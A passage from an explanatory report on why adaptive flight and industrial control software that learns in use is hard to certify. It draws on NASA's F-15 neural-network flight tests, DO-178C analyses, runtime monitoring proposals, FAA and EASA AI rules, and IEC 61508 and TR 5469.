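| Stabilator frozen 4 degrees away | B | 3 | pitch 4, roll 4 |

Adaptation helped both pilots with the canard failure. With the frozen stabilator, it left Pilot A no worse off in this task but gave Pilot B serious trouble in roll. Pilot B experienced pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's mistimed corrections keep the aircraft swinging.

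The pilots were adapting too. Pilot A's rating of the same failure improved from 5 to 3 between flights without help from the network. Bomben and colleagues suggested using guest pilots who had not practised with the milder failures. With two pilots and a handful of flights, a one-point difference means little, but a 7 from a pilot who had given a 3 or 4 is harder to dismiss.

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, traces the roll problem to a single weight that fed the measured roll rate into the pitch controls. This reduced the unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled, but also distorted the roll response. Tests in a mathematical model of the aircraft confirmed that another weight could have corrected the distortion. In flight that weight hardly changed, because the roll errors were too small to exceed the dead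 zone, even while the aircraft was oscillating. A smaller dead zone would have allowed the correction, at the risk of making the network react to noise.

Without adaptation, the three frozen-stabilator failures had almost the same effect on small manoeuvres. The large differences between flights came from what the networks had learned, which depended partly on how each pilot flew. Tests of a learning controller with one pilot are therefore a less reliable guide to how it will behave with another pilot than they would be if the controller were fixed.

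Burken and colleagues also found a fault in the choice of inputs. One input to each network was computed from the same error as the learning signal, so the two usually had the same sign and their product pushed the weight in one direction, much as the noise term *n*² does in the roll example. A delay of four or five computing cycles (50 to 62.5 milliseconds) made this worse by producing errors that increased the weight. The resulting higher gain produced oscillations that increased the weight again.

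Gen 2 had a mathematical proof that its errors and weights would remain bounded. Such a proof does not rule out bounded oscillations, which can make an aircraft very hard to fly.

The improved version, Gen 2a, replaced the troublesome inputs, simplified the dead zones, slowed learning during abrupt manoeuvres and made unused weights decay. With the stabilator frozen at its normal position, the average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without adaptation, 5 with Gen 2 and 3 with Gen 2a. In a test of rolling from one bank angle to another, the largest roll-rate error fell from about 14 degrees per second without adaptation to 7 with Gen 2a. The learning controller could outperform the fixed one, but only after engineers had studied its failures in flight and redesigned it. Bomben and colleagues had already said that the amount of tuning Gen 2 needed contradicted the promise of coping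 with unforeseen failures.

### L1 adaptive control

In the roll example, the learned correction *âx* goes straight to the control surfaces. If *γ* is large, the estimate can jump, and the surfaces jump with it. L1 adaptive control puts a low-pass filter between the estimate and the surfaces, which lets slow changes through and blocks fast ones. The estimator can then run as fast as the computer allows, because its quickest corrections never reach the surfaces. Designers no longer have to give up tolerance of delay to get faster learning. However, the controller cannot cancel a disturbance that changes faster than the filter allows, no matter how quickly it learns. The designer still has to balance performance against robustness, but does so by choosing a fixed filter that engineers can analyse before flight.

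NASA tested L1 control on AirSTAR, a remotely piloted scale-model airliner built for flights too risky for a crew. Nine controllers from several research groups qualified for these flights, but pilots cleared only the L1 design to fly in and beyond a stall, when the wings lose much of their lift. The University of Illinois' *Applications in Flight Control* reports that the L1 controller kept the aircraft's behaviour predictable after simulated failures and reduced the pilot's workload.

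The first crewed tests of L1 control used a Learjet whose computers could imitate other aircraft and various faults. According to the University of Illinois, the aim was to find out whether the controller could preserve normal handling after a failure and prevent the kind of pilot interaction that had caused problems on the F-15. After two days of testing above 10,000 feet, the evaluators judged the system safe to use near the ground. The Learjet then made eight touch-and-go landings with the controller engaged, some with simulated failures.

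These results are better than Gen 2's, but the aircraft, failures and tasks were all different, so the comparison does not show how L1 control would have done on the F-15. Hovakimyan, one of the method's developers, works at the university that produced much of the published account.

### Why airliners did not follow

According to Nguyen, no adaptive flight control software had been certified for commercial airspace by 2018. The IEEE Control Systems Society timeline shows that adaptive control had already gone into production on guided bombs, which fly only once and have no pilot whose inputs could conflict with the controller's.

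A learning controller would also add little to an airliner in normal flight, where scheduled gains work well because manufacturers model and test the aerodynamics thoroughly before the aircraft enters service. A good fixed controller can even cope with some damage. The F-15's conventional controller handled the simulated failures well enough that Bomben and colleagues found it difficult to tell how much the network was contributing. A learning controller would therefore help mainly in rare emergencies, but it could learn something wrong whenever it was switched on. Designers could leave it off until something broke, but then they would need a reliable way to detect the damage, and the network would have to learn during the emergency. On one F-15 flight, Pilot A noticed a significant improvement only after about 30 seconds.

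Nguyen lists several things that certification would need but that did not yet exist, including agreed design requirements, standard simulations for comparing controllers, and tools for monitoring the learning in flight. Nguyen suggests that the lack of practical tools for analysing stability may be one of the biggest barriers. For a conventional controller, engineers can calculate a stability margin, the extra gain or delay the aircraft could take before it oscillated out of control. The usual proofs for adaptive controllers show that the system is stable under their assumptions, but not how close it is to instability. In a controller like Gen 2, the margin also changes in flight as the weights change.

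## An adaptive flight controller checked against DO-178C, and aviation's rule on learning systems

The maker of an adaptive controller would have to satisfy DO-178C's objectives, or show something equivalent, to put it in an airliner. In the second half of their study for the FAA, Wilkinson and colleagues checked one controller design against the standard to find out which objectives would cause trouble.

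The team first sorted adaptive systems by purpose, by what changes, by when and where it changes, and by how the system learns. One may control the aircraft, monitor its health or plan its route. It may work out its changes on board or receive them from the ground, and it may adapt continuously or only after a trigger. The systems varied so much that the team gave up on a general answer and chose a single type.

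Their controller compares the aircraft's response with an expected response and calculates better operating parameters on board. It adopts the new values only when triggered, for example by a pilot's command, a health-monitoring system or a detected failure, and otherwise its configuration stays fixed. The team set two safety requirements: each parameter must stay within a range that guarantees stability and controllability, and the control error must shrink almost to zero.

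The team left out gain-scheduled controllers because these have only a few predetermined states, which DO-178C's standard methods can already verify. They also left out pretrained controllers that stay frozen in use. They excluded programs that rewrite their own code, as well as genetic algorithms, which randomly vary a population of candidate solutions and keep the fittest, because both looked too hard to model for automated analysis. The study's fairly hopeful conclusions therefore concern a controller chosen partly because the team could analyse it. They thought their recommendations would probably apply more widely, but they did not try them on self-modifying code.

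### Which objectives become harder

The controller's parameters are real numbers, so even a narrow range contains infinitely many values, and nobody can test them all. The team thought that review and conventional analysis couldn't show that every requirement holds for every value either. They went through DO-178C's objectives with this limitation in mind.

| Work under DO-178C | Harder for this controller? | Reason |
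|---|---|---|
| Dividing system requirements into software requirements | Yes | Stability belongs to the aircraft and controller together, and engineers may lose it when they split it into smaller requirements |
| Traceability | Yes | The links must account for all the behaviour that learning can produce, and show that none of it is unintended |
| Predicting the correct test results | Yes | The right output depends on what the controller has learned so far |
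| Finding the worst-case running time and memory use | Yes | Both may vary with the learned values |
| Structural coverage | Yes | It measures which code the tests exercised, not which learned values they tried |
| Producing the executable program and loading it on the target computer | No | |
| Following design and coding standards | Perhaps not | |
| Keeping separate parts of the software from interfering | Possibly not | |
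| Explaining discrepancies in test results | Possibly not | |

The team ran short of resources and did not finish the analysis. For example, they gave no verdict on tests of how software components pass data and control to one another.

Two copies of this controller that start from identical conditions, including identical learned values, behave identically, so randomness is not what makes test results hard to predict. A tester can load a set of learned values, calculate what the controller should do and compare that with what it does. But the tester has to decide which sets to load, and in service it may be impossible to observe which set the controller has reached.

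The design determines how much harder the timing analysis becomes. The F-15's Gen 2 networks had a fixed number of weights, so each update took about the same amount of arithmetic whatever the weights' values. Wilkinson and colleagues warn about networks that add units as they learn, because these could grow too large to finish their calculations in time.

Tool qualification establishes whether developers can trust a tool in place of the checks it removes. The study's main text finds no need to change the existing guidance on qualification, but its detailed analysis lists difficulties in qualifying tools that generate adaptive code and tools meant to simulate everything the controller might do. Both findings can be true if the guidance stays the same but developers find it harder to meet.

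### Complete code coverage, wrong learned value

The roll controller from the previous section shows why structural coverage reveals so little here. Its command is *u* = *k*(*r* − *x*) − *âx*, where *â* is the learned estimate. Substituting this into the aircraft's equation gives

d*x*/d*t* = (*a* − *k* − *â*)*x* + *kr*

If *â* is held fixed, the roll rate settles when the bracket is negative and grows without limit when it is positive. For example, when *a* is 1 and *k* is 2, setting *â* to 0 makes the bracket −1 and the aircraft is stable, but setting *â* to −2 makes the bracket +1 and the aircraft rolls out of control.

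The program performs the same multiplications and subtractions in both cases. One test with *â* at 0 executes every statement, and the code contains no decisions, so MC/DC requires no further tests. Coverage would therefore reach 100 percent even if no one had tested the dangerous value.

Structural coverage does not check every value of every variable in ordinary software either. But in a fixed controller, engineers choose constants such as *k* and test the program with those values, while the adaptive controller sets *â* after testing has ended.

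In *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software*, Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues at the University of York (2007) reached a similar conclusion about neural networks. They described a network as a fixed program that interprets a set of learned rules. Developers could show that this program meets DO-178B at the required level and still not know what the controller would do, because they had not examined the rules. The team suggested defining adaptive systems as those for which conventional safety arguments could be misleading.

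In the roll example, one line of algebra can cover infinitely many learned values, which tests cannot do. Suppose the engineers know that *a* never exceeds 1.5. Then the bracket is at most −0.5 for any *â* of zero or more. The engineers can add a limiter that keeps *â* from going below zero, and test the limiter like any other software.

However, the argument depends on the limit for *a*. If damage raises *a* to 3, the bracket is +1 when *â* is 0, so the limiter permits a value of *â* that makes the aircraft unstable.

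### Five objectives for the whole system

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend much the same procedure on a larger scale. They conclude that the difficulty of testing an adaptive system is "insuperable unless guided by analysis", and that engineers should settle what makes the system safe before the software work begins. They propose five objectives:

1. During development, show that the learning is stable and converges. Engineers state the assumptions behind the proof, limit the learned values, and specify what the system must do if a monitor raises an alarm.
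2. In flight, check that the learning remains stable and convergent. Limiters hold the inputs and learned values within range, and recovery logic takes over if a check fails.
3. Let the adaptive part control the aircraft only when appropriate.
4. Prevent dangerous jolts when it takes over or hands back control. A fader can blend the two controllers' commands, and the adaptive part can start learning before anyone needs it.
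5. Stop the controller from learning noise, or drifting away from a good solution when the aircraft's motion contains too little information.

These objectives can conflict. For the fifth, the team suggests dead bands, but the F-15's similar dead zones also blocked a useful correction. The second objective requires a safe range and a fallback, and these may not exist when the adaptive part sets the controller's gains directly. Approval might then depend entirely on analysis done before the flight, which is one reason the team was interested in L1 control and its guarantees.

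Much of that analysis would use formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that a design or program has a stated property. DO-178C came with supplements on formal methods and model-based software development. DO-178B had neither, and the team considered it inadequate for adaptive systems. They recommended combining proof, simulation and testing, and organising the evidence in a safety case. They thought this would need no major change to the regulatory framework, although some of the necessary tools did not yet exist.

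The York team had been less enthusiastic about formal methods, because engineers struggle to build a formal model that accurately represents both a learning system and its surroundings. The team preferred to argue from the behaviour of the finished product. Developers could run the adaptive controller alongside a conventional one and show that the two behave alike wherever the conventional one is safe, then show that the adaptive controller is also safe in some conditions where the conventional one is not. The second step is harder because it relies on simulating the right kinds of damage.

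### Two missing techniques

According to Wilkinson and colleagues, two techniques that the approach needed were unknown in 2016.

One was a way to divide the learned state space, all the values the learned parameters could take, into a manageable number of regions. Testers already do this with ordinary inputs by grouping values that the program should treat alike, such as all fuel levels below a full tank, and testing a few from each group. In the roll example, the learned values fall into two groups, above and below *a* − *k*. That boundary is easy to find with algebra because there is only one learned number. A network with many interacting weights has no such obvious boundary.

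The other was a measure of how much of the learned state space the developers had verified, comparable to structural coverage for code. Without it, a team has no principled way to tell whether it has run enough simulations.

Partial versions of the first technique predate the FAA study. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, by the NASA engineer Jacklin (2008), describes a method that divides a controller's parameter space into acceptable and failing regions. It also describes a tool called RASCLE, which finds unstable regions in fewer simulations by looking for the direction in which stability falls fastest. Such a search can find dangerous regions but cannot show that it has found them all.

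Researchers have since proposed coverage measures for neural networks, such as neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that become active at some point during the tests. It measures how thoroughly the tests exercise one fixed set of weights. For a controller that keeps learning, testers would also need to know how many of the possible sets of weights they had covered, which neuron coverage does not measure.

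### Evidence without a precedent

Eight years before the FAA study, Jacklin divided the work under DO-178B into 25 items and marked 6 as harder for adaptive systems: the performance requirements, the software requirements, the verification plan, the test cases, the overall certification plan and the records of the software's development. Jacklin did not mark the traceability document as harder, although Wilkinson and colleagues expected traceability to be difficult. A likely explanation is that a team can write the document without much trouble but cannot easily show that its links cover everything the controller might learn.

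Some developers were more optimistic and argued that existing methods could satisfy every guideline in DO-178B. Jacklin accepted that they could write the requirements and test plans. But DO-178B provides no measure of whether those plans are good enough. The FAA and the engineer designated to review the project have to judge this, and they had no approved adaptive controller to compare with.

Several ordinary practices also work badly with learning controllers. For example, designers of critical systems sometimes write two different programs for the same job and treat a disagreement between them as a sign of a fault. Two learning controllers could reach the right result by different routes and disagree along the way, even though neither was faulty.

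DO-178B also recommends defining the tests before writing code. In practice, engineers found acceptable learning rates by trial and error in simulation, and often kept no record of failed attempts.

Several sets of weights can give the same output, so there may be no single correct set for testers to check the learned weights against. A controller that flies well also generates little error to learn from. Engineers can add small disturbances to keep it learning, but these make the flight less steady.

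Jacklin also had doubts about stability proofs. The usual proof needs a mathematical model of the aircraft in every condition of interest, and damage may make that model wrong. The proof can show that the aircraft will eventually return to a stable state without showing how quickly, and slow learning is of little use to a pilot who is losing control. Certification officials may also give little weight to a proof that only specialists can follow. Jacklin thought it quite possible that such proofs would never provide enough assurance, and expected detailed simulation to play a larger part.

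The size of the learned state space is also a problem for simulation. A common approach was to choose a few values for each parameter and simulate every combination. Three parameters with five values each need 125 runs. With five values each, the 23 weights of the F-15's Gen 2 networks would need about 12 quadrillion runs, even at a single airspeed and altitude.

Jacklin saw two ways forward: give the controller a narrower task with more specific requirements, or monitor it continuously in service. Making the controller a tool the pilot switches on might also allow approval at a less demanding safety level. The Garmin autopilot in some Cirrus light aircraft was a partial precedent. Its wing-leveling button can recover the aircraft from 75 degrees of roll and 50 degrees of pitch, but it was approved as part of an autopilot, not as an adaptive controller.

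### Moving some of the checks into flight

In *Runtime Certification?* (2008), Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, argued that monitoring should count towards certification. Rushby noted that certified systems seldom cause accidents in the conditions their designers anticipated. Failures are more likely to come from a false assumption.

One such failure occurred on a Boeing 777 near Perth in August 2005. A unit that supplied motion data to the autopilot restarted while two of its accelerometers were faulty. The restart routine allowed for at most one faulty accelerometer. The autopilot then made a series of wild manoeuvres in response to essentially random inputs.

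Rushby proposed writing the assurance argument in the form

*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, *S* ⊢ *R*

which means that the requirement *R* follows from the design *S* together with the assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ. Once engineers have written the assumptions down, they can look for evidence for each one before release, and have the system check some of them in operation. In the roll example, one assumption is that *a* stays below 1.5. If the aircraft could estimate *a* reliably in flight, a monitor could raise an alarm when damage pushed it past that limit.

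Not every assumption can be checked this way. Rushby concedes that direct monitoring would not have been feasible on the 777, because a system cannot always identify its faulty components. Developers could instead record how the software behaves during testing and use a monitor to detect departures from that pattern. A departure might be a fault or just a harmless situation that nobody had tested, so in many cases the monitor should only log it.

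Developers also need to choose the right properties to monitor. Checking again in flight that the software meets its detailed requirements would achieve little, because critical software usually does, and the requirements may be wrong. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power because the tanks feeding them had run dry, while other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel-control computer had calculated the right commands for the pumps but could not send them.

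A monitor can catch a violation of "the pumps run at least once an hour" but not of "the pumps will eventually run", because the pumps could still run later. Rushby suggests taking the properties to monitor from the safety analysis of the whole aircraft.

*How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?* (Rushby, 2008) argues that if some adaptation moves into operation, some of the assurance should move there too, without replacing the checks before release. *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* (Rushby, 2009) explains why standards such as DO-178B make this difficult. Such standards work well in conservative fields, where committees have time to learn from earlier systems, but in a fast-moving field developers may build new kinds of system before anyone has enough experience to write a standard for them.

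Runtime certification still requires someone to show before release that the monitor works and checks the right properties, and that the aircraft can respond safely to an alarm.

Rushby was also sceptical about the kind of arrangement Wilkinson and colleagues later studied, in which new parameters take effect after damage or failure. In the slides *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby considers an aircraft with a conventional controller for normal flight and an adaptive one for use after damage. Rushby thinks an automatic switch between them would be impossible to certify, and that pilots would never use a manual one. Engineers would also find it almost impossible to state useful assumptions about the damage. For instance, a piece of wing might break off cleanly, or stay attached and flap.

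Rushby saw more promise in using adaptation on a healthy aircraft. Conventional controllers often need as many as 30 sets of gains, and engineers have to certify each one. Instead, a few cruder controllers could keep the aircraft safe while an adaptive controller improved its efficiency. This would be easier to certify, but it wouldn't help rescue damaged aircraft, which was the main reason for wanting adaptive control.

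### Learned and learning systems

One of the seven guiding principles in the FAA's 2024 roadmap is to distinguish learned AI, which stays fixed in use, from learning AI, which keeps changing. The agency avoided the more common terms "offline" and "online" learning because readers might think "online" meant connected to the internet.

The FAA wants separate assurance methods for learned AI and learning AI. *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, published by Military Aerospace, quotes the agency's warning that learning AI may adapt in ways that degrade its performance and weaken its "original safety profile". The roadmap's chapter on aircraft certification applies the principles only to learned AI.

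The roadmap is a plan rather than a regulation, and it does not ban learning in flight. But it acknowledges that the industry has no established method for assuring the safety of AI. Designers have to develop their own methods and get the FAA's agreement. The agency plans to start with lower-risk uses and adjust its methods as it gains experience.

It also insists that the designer, not the AI, is responsible for whether a system meets its requirements. A designer can accept that responsibility fairly easily for a frozen model, because its weights are the same on every flight. With a learning system, the designer would have to answer for behaviour that depends on what each aircraft has encountered since delivery.

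Europe has started to write formal rules. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the rules on the agency's concept paper for Level 1 and Level 2 machine-learning applications. Level 1 covers AI that assists people, and Level 2 covers AI that works with them in a team. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and opened it to comment for three months (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

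The first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). A supervised system learns from examples with known answers, while an unsupervised system looks for patterns without being given answers. Neither term specifies whether learning may continue in flight. The controller that Wilkinson and colleagues chose uses supervised learning in flight, whereas the fuel gauge's network finished its supervised learning before release.

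Manufacturers will also need a technical standard that describes how to meet such rules. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE has been working on one since 2019. The standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, will cover the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish it in June 2026, according to its presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that June, still listed ED-324 as under development.

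The committee has already planned two additions, which EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists with a target date of 30 June 2027. One is a document of supporting information. The other will analyze the gaps in ED-324 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

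## Industrial safety: IEC 61508 and Europe's rule on self-evolving machinery

Aviation committees are still writing their standard for machine learning, but IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, already mentions artificial intelligence by name.

Engineers who build industrial safety systems had a similar argument about software. Until the 1980s they used relays, electrically operated switches whose wiring was fairly easy to follow and check. When programmable controllers arrived, engineers objected that software was harder to inspect, that a fault could stay hidden until unusual conditions triggered it, and that people could easily change a program and break something (Lundteigen, 2026, *Functional Safety*). The first edition of IEC 61508, published in 1998, accepted software if developers followed set methods for specifying, writing, checking and modifying it.

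### How the standard grades techniques

Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers software. It contains tables of techniques, with a grade for each safety integrity level (SIL). The grades are highly recommended (HR), recommended (R) and not recommended (NR), and a dash means that the standard takes no position. Four of the entries are:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly typed programming language | HR | HR | HR | HR |
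| Language subset that leaves out error-prone features | – | – | HR | HR |
| Artificial intelligence – fault correction | – | NR | NR | NR |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | – | NR | NR | NR |

"Not recommended" means that the standard advises against the technique but does not ban it outright. A developer who still wants to use it should explain why during safety planning and get the assessor's agreement, as should a developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique. On the F-35, two managers could approve an exception to the rule against self-modifying code. Under IEC 61508, the developer has to convince an assessor, who at SIL 4 should come from a separate organisation, according to The 61508 Association's guide for assessors, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023).

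The standard also grades supporting evidence by its rigour. R1, the weakest grade, includes field trials and tests based mainly on judgement. R2 evidence has objective criteria, such as a coverage target, and R3 evidence rests on systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof. The informal guidance is to aim for at least R1 at SIL 1 and 2, R2 where available at SIL 3, and the highest rigour available at SIL 4. A developer using AI at SIL 3 would therefore need more than a record of successful trials.

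### Does the AI entry cover machine learning?

Lundteigen concludes from a strict reading that the standard's 2010 edition does not permit AI. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chipmaker, also applies the entry to AI in general, but only as advice against using AI above SIL 1. It lists excessive complexity among the main objections.

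The entry's full name, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", suggests a narrower reading. It appears in a table about software architecture, alongside other ways of coping with faults, such as error-detecting codes and retrying a failed step. Part 7 of the standard, which describes the techniques, describes this one as AI that forecasts faults, corrects them and supports supervision, using rules that developers can derive from the specification. That sounds like the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s, which applied rules written by people. On this reading, the standard advises against letting an AI repair a running safety system, but has no entry for a neural network trained to detect people near a machine.

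The narrower reading fits the text better, but it doesn't help developers much, because Lundteigen's reasons for excluding AI come from other parts of the standard, which would apply even without the AI entry. Developers have to show that the software's specification is correct, that the design is free of built-in faults, and that people can understand the software and predict its behaviour. A trained network's specification is largely implicit in its training data, and nobody can review its weights as they would review source code.

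The standard's entry on dynamic reconfiguration may also apply to a system that keeps learning. The technique was originally a way to survive hardware failures by moving a failed processor's tasks to processors that still work. Engineers can test every such arrangement in advance, yet the standard advises against the technique from SIL 2 upwards. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), extends the term to learning. Its example is a robot whose weights change as it learns from its own experience. If this extension is right, IEC 61508 advises against online learning at SIL 2 and above even if its AI entry covers only fault correction.

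### The procedure for changing safety software

IEC 61508 provides for changes to safety software during its life. For example, a reactor's shutdown system might close the feed valve at 10 bar, and the operators might want to raise the limit to 11 bar because shutdowns keep interrupting production.

They start with a written request that states the proposed change, the reason for it and the hazards it may affect. Nobody may start work until an authorised person has approved the request. Engineers then carry out an impact analysis, which must also cover effects on other systems. They might find that an alarm assumes the old limit, or that 11 bar leaves too little time to close the valve before the vessel is in danger.

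If the change affects safety, the team returns to the appropriate phase of the safety lifecycle, the standard's sequence of steps from concept to decommissioning. To correct a coding error, the team may only need to return to the coding phase. But the pressure limit came from the hazard analysis, and Lundteigen notes that changing such a value may mean revising that analysis. The team then plans the work, assigns it to named, competent people, and tests the changed modules and any others the change affects. They may also have to revalidate the whole system, depending on the SIL and the extent of the change. Under the 61508 Association's guide, assessors should look for records of each step.

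If the program raised its own limit to 11 bar, perhaps after a long record of harmless pressure peaks, nobody would have checked whether the vessel could withstand the higher pressure.

Impact analysis is difficult even for ordinary software. Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues note in *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?* that IEC 61508 requires the analysis without explaining how to do it, and that inadequate reports have delayed products by months or even years. They consider traceability essential to the analysis.

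Neural networks lack this traceability, and they also make testing harder. In ordinary safety software, engineers usually design the protections against different hazards so that they can test each one separately. TR 5469 warns that trained models lose this separation. If engineers add training examples to improve the response to one hazard, they may also change the response to another. Unless they can confine the effect, they may have to retest the whole model after every update.

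TR 5469 suggests that developers prepare for updates during development by listing the events that could make a change necessary and writing a protocol for changing the model when one occurs. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) proposes a separate component that retrains the model offline under human supervision. The new version would replace the old one only after further verification, so the model in use would always be frozen.

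### A changing controller and a fixed shutdown

Process plants can still use controllers that adapt, because engineers can separate control from protection. Ladkin (2008) explains in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* that the standard distinguishes the equipment, the system that controls it, and the safety-related systems that reduce its risk. A control system may or may not be safety-related itself.

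In the reactor, a self-tuning controller might regulate the feed to keep the pressure at 8 bar, adjusting its gains as the catalyst ages. A separate shutdown system, with its own sensor, computer and valve, stops the feed if the pressure reaches 10 bar, whatever the controller is doing. The controller cannot alter the shutdown program or its limit, so engineers can keep a fixed baseline for the shutdown system while the controller changes.

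The separate sensor matters as much as the separate program. If both systems used one sensor and it began to read 3 bar too low, both would receive a reading of 8 bar when the true pressure was 11, and the shutdown system would not act.

If control and shutdown share a computer, IEC 61508 requires developers to treat all the software as safety-related unless they can show that the two functions are adequately independent. According to The 61508 Association, independence includes separating their memory, processor time, inputs and outputs, so that the controller can never take resources the shutdown function needs. Without that independence, the adaptive controller would have to meet the requirements for the shutdown function's safety integrity level (SIL).

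Because the shutdown program is fixed, it can also check itself with a checksum. IEC (2000), an earlier edition of the standard's guide to techniques, advised that software should confirm it is complete, especially after maintenance.

The controller still affects safety, even when it is separate from the shutdown system. Suppose the pressure reaches 10 bar once every ten years, and the shutdown system fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. A dangerous overpressure would then occur about once in 10,000 years. If the controller learned a bad setting that pushed the pressure to 10 bar ten times a year, the interval would fall to about 100 years, even though the shutdown system was just as reliable.

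In such calculations, IEC 61508 does not let analysts assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once per 100,000 hours unless its developers treat it as a safety-related system. Analysts also need evidence for the rate they assume, which is harder to provide if the controller keeps changing.

Separation works well for the reactor because closing the feed valve makes it safe. Some equipment cannot be made safe so simply. Lundteigen notes that in many machines and railway signalling systems, safety depends on control functions that operate continuously, so those functions fall within functional safety. Similarly, switching off an aircraft's flight controller does not make the aircraft safe. In such cases, a fixed monitor can hand control to a simpler controller, but that controller must be able to keep the equipment operating.

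### Operating evidence after a change

Developers may want to argue that a system is safe because it has run for a long time without a dangerous failure. A short calculation shows how much operating experience this argument would need.

Suppose dangerous failures occur at random at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is

*P*(no failures) = e^(−*λT*)

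To find the 95% upper bound on *λ*, set this probability to 5%. At any higher rate, a failure-free period of this length would be less than 5% likely. This gives

*λ* = ln(20)/*T* ≈ 3/*T*

For safety functions that operate continuously, IEC 61508 requires fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour at SIL 3. To show this with 95% confidence, developers would need about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure. That would take one machine running nonstop more than 3,400 years, or 1,000 identical machines about three and a half years.

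If the system changes every 100 hours and the developers may not carry any evidence from one version to the next, the best bound they can obtain for a single machine is 3/100, or 0.03 failures per hour. That is about one failure every 33 hours, and 300,000 times the SIL 3 limit. The system may be far safer, but 100 hours without a failure are too few to show it.

A large fleet helps only if its machines change together. If 300,000 machines all ran the same version for 100 hours, they would accumulate the necessary 30 million hours before the next update. If each machine learned separately, each would run its own version, and their hours could not simply be added together.

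The calculation also assumes that the machine's surroundings stay the same. Software does not wear out, so its failures come from design faults that particular inputs trigger. The failure rate depends on how often those inputs occur, so a program with an excellent record on one production line could fail within a day on another.

A shutdown system that seldom has to act should be assessed by counting demands rather than operating hours, because most of those hours don't test whether it would work. If it succeeds on all of *n* independent demands, the 95% upper bound on its probability of failure per demand is about 3/*n*. To show a probability below one in 1,000, developers would need about 3,000 demands without a failure, which a single reactor would never produce in normal service. They can simulate the demands on a test bench, provided the simulated conditions match those the plant would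 meet.

### When old evidence still counts

Requiring engineers to discard all earlier evidence after every change is often too strict. If the reactor's controller changes but its independent shutdown system does not, the old tests of the shutdown program remain valid. Engineers only have to check that the change has not affected how often the shutdown system must act or the conditions it will face.

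Evidence can also carry over from one setting to another when a proof covers every permitted setting, as with the limiter on the roll controller's learned value. But the failure record from one setting does not automatically apply to another, because the controller might perform worse in ways the proof does not cover.

A less certain argument relies on the process that produces the updates. If 1,000 past updates caused no failures, developers might expect the next one to be safe. This inference is reasonable if the new update resembles the old ones and the developers make and check it in the same way. It is much weaker if the changes accumulate, because the thousandth version may be very different from the first. It is weaker still if the system can change the method that produces its own updates, because the past record comes from a different process.

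Small doubts also add up. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that each update makes the system no more dangerous, and suppose their errors are independent. After 100 updates, the chance that none made the system more dangerous is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At one update every 100 hours, 100 updates take less than 14 months.

### How TR 5469 classifies AI

TR 5469 sorts AI by how well developers can assure its safety and by what it does in the system. Class I covers AI that developers can build and review under existing safety standards, such as a simple formula whose parameters an engineer chose by hand. For Class II, developers can fill the gaps in those standards with additional methods. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently. Different parts of one system can belong to different classes. The code library that multiplies a neural network's numbers might be Class I, while the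 trained network is Class II or III.

The report also defines six usage levels. They might apply to the reactor as follows:

| Level | Role of the AI | Possible example | May it learn in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to make decisions automatically | Decides when to close the feed valve | No |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | Reports signs of wear in the valve | No |
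| B1 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can make automatic decisions | Helps write the shutdown program | No |
| B2 | Used only in development, where the resulting function makes no automatic decisions | Helps write a diagnostic display | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Controls the pressure, and so affects how often the shutdown system must act | No |
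| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Forecasts sales on an isolated computer | Yes |

The table's final column is stricter than the ordinary separation between control and protection. A self-tuning pressure controller can change how often the shutdown system has to act, which is TR 5469's example of level C. If the controller counts as AI, the table would allow it to learn only during development. Elsewhere, TR 5469 says only that developers should consider systems that change their own behaviour "very carefully" before using them at levels A to C.

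The report's caution about level C makes sense for a controller that learns by trial and error. It warns that a system could be dangerous if it explored random settings while connected to a hazardous process. The shutdown system might catch each mistake, but the more experiments go wrong, the more likely it is to fail at least once.

TR 5469 is informative, so it imposes no requirements, and it presents the classification as an example. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, recommends using the framework to judge how AI could affect safety. It suggests regular monitoring and frequent retesting for AI whose behaviour may change in operation and, in many cases, a fixed set of rules that keeps the AI within safe limits.

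### The standards still to come

ISO and IEC are turning TR 5469 into ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification with requirements. According to the IET, they approved the project in September 2023 and planned to publish the specification in 2026. In July 2026, Lundteigen still described the work as in progress.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 was also still current in July 2026. TR 5469 reports that the standard's entries on AI fault correction and dynamic reconfiguration are under review for future editions.

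### Europe's machinery regulation

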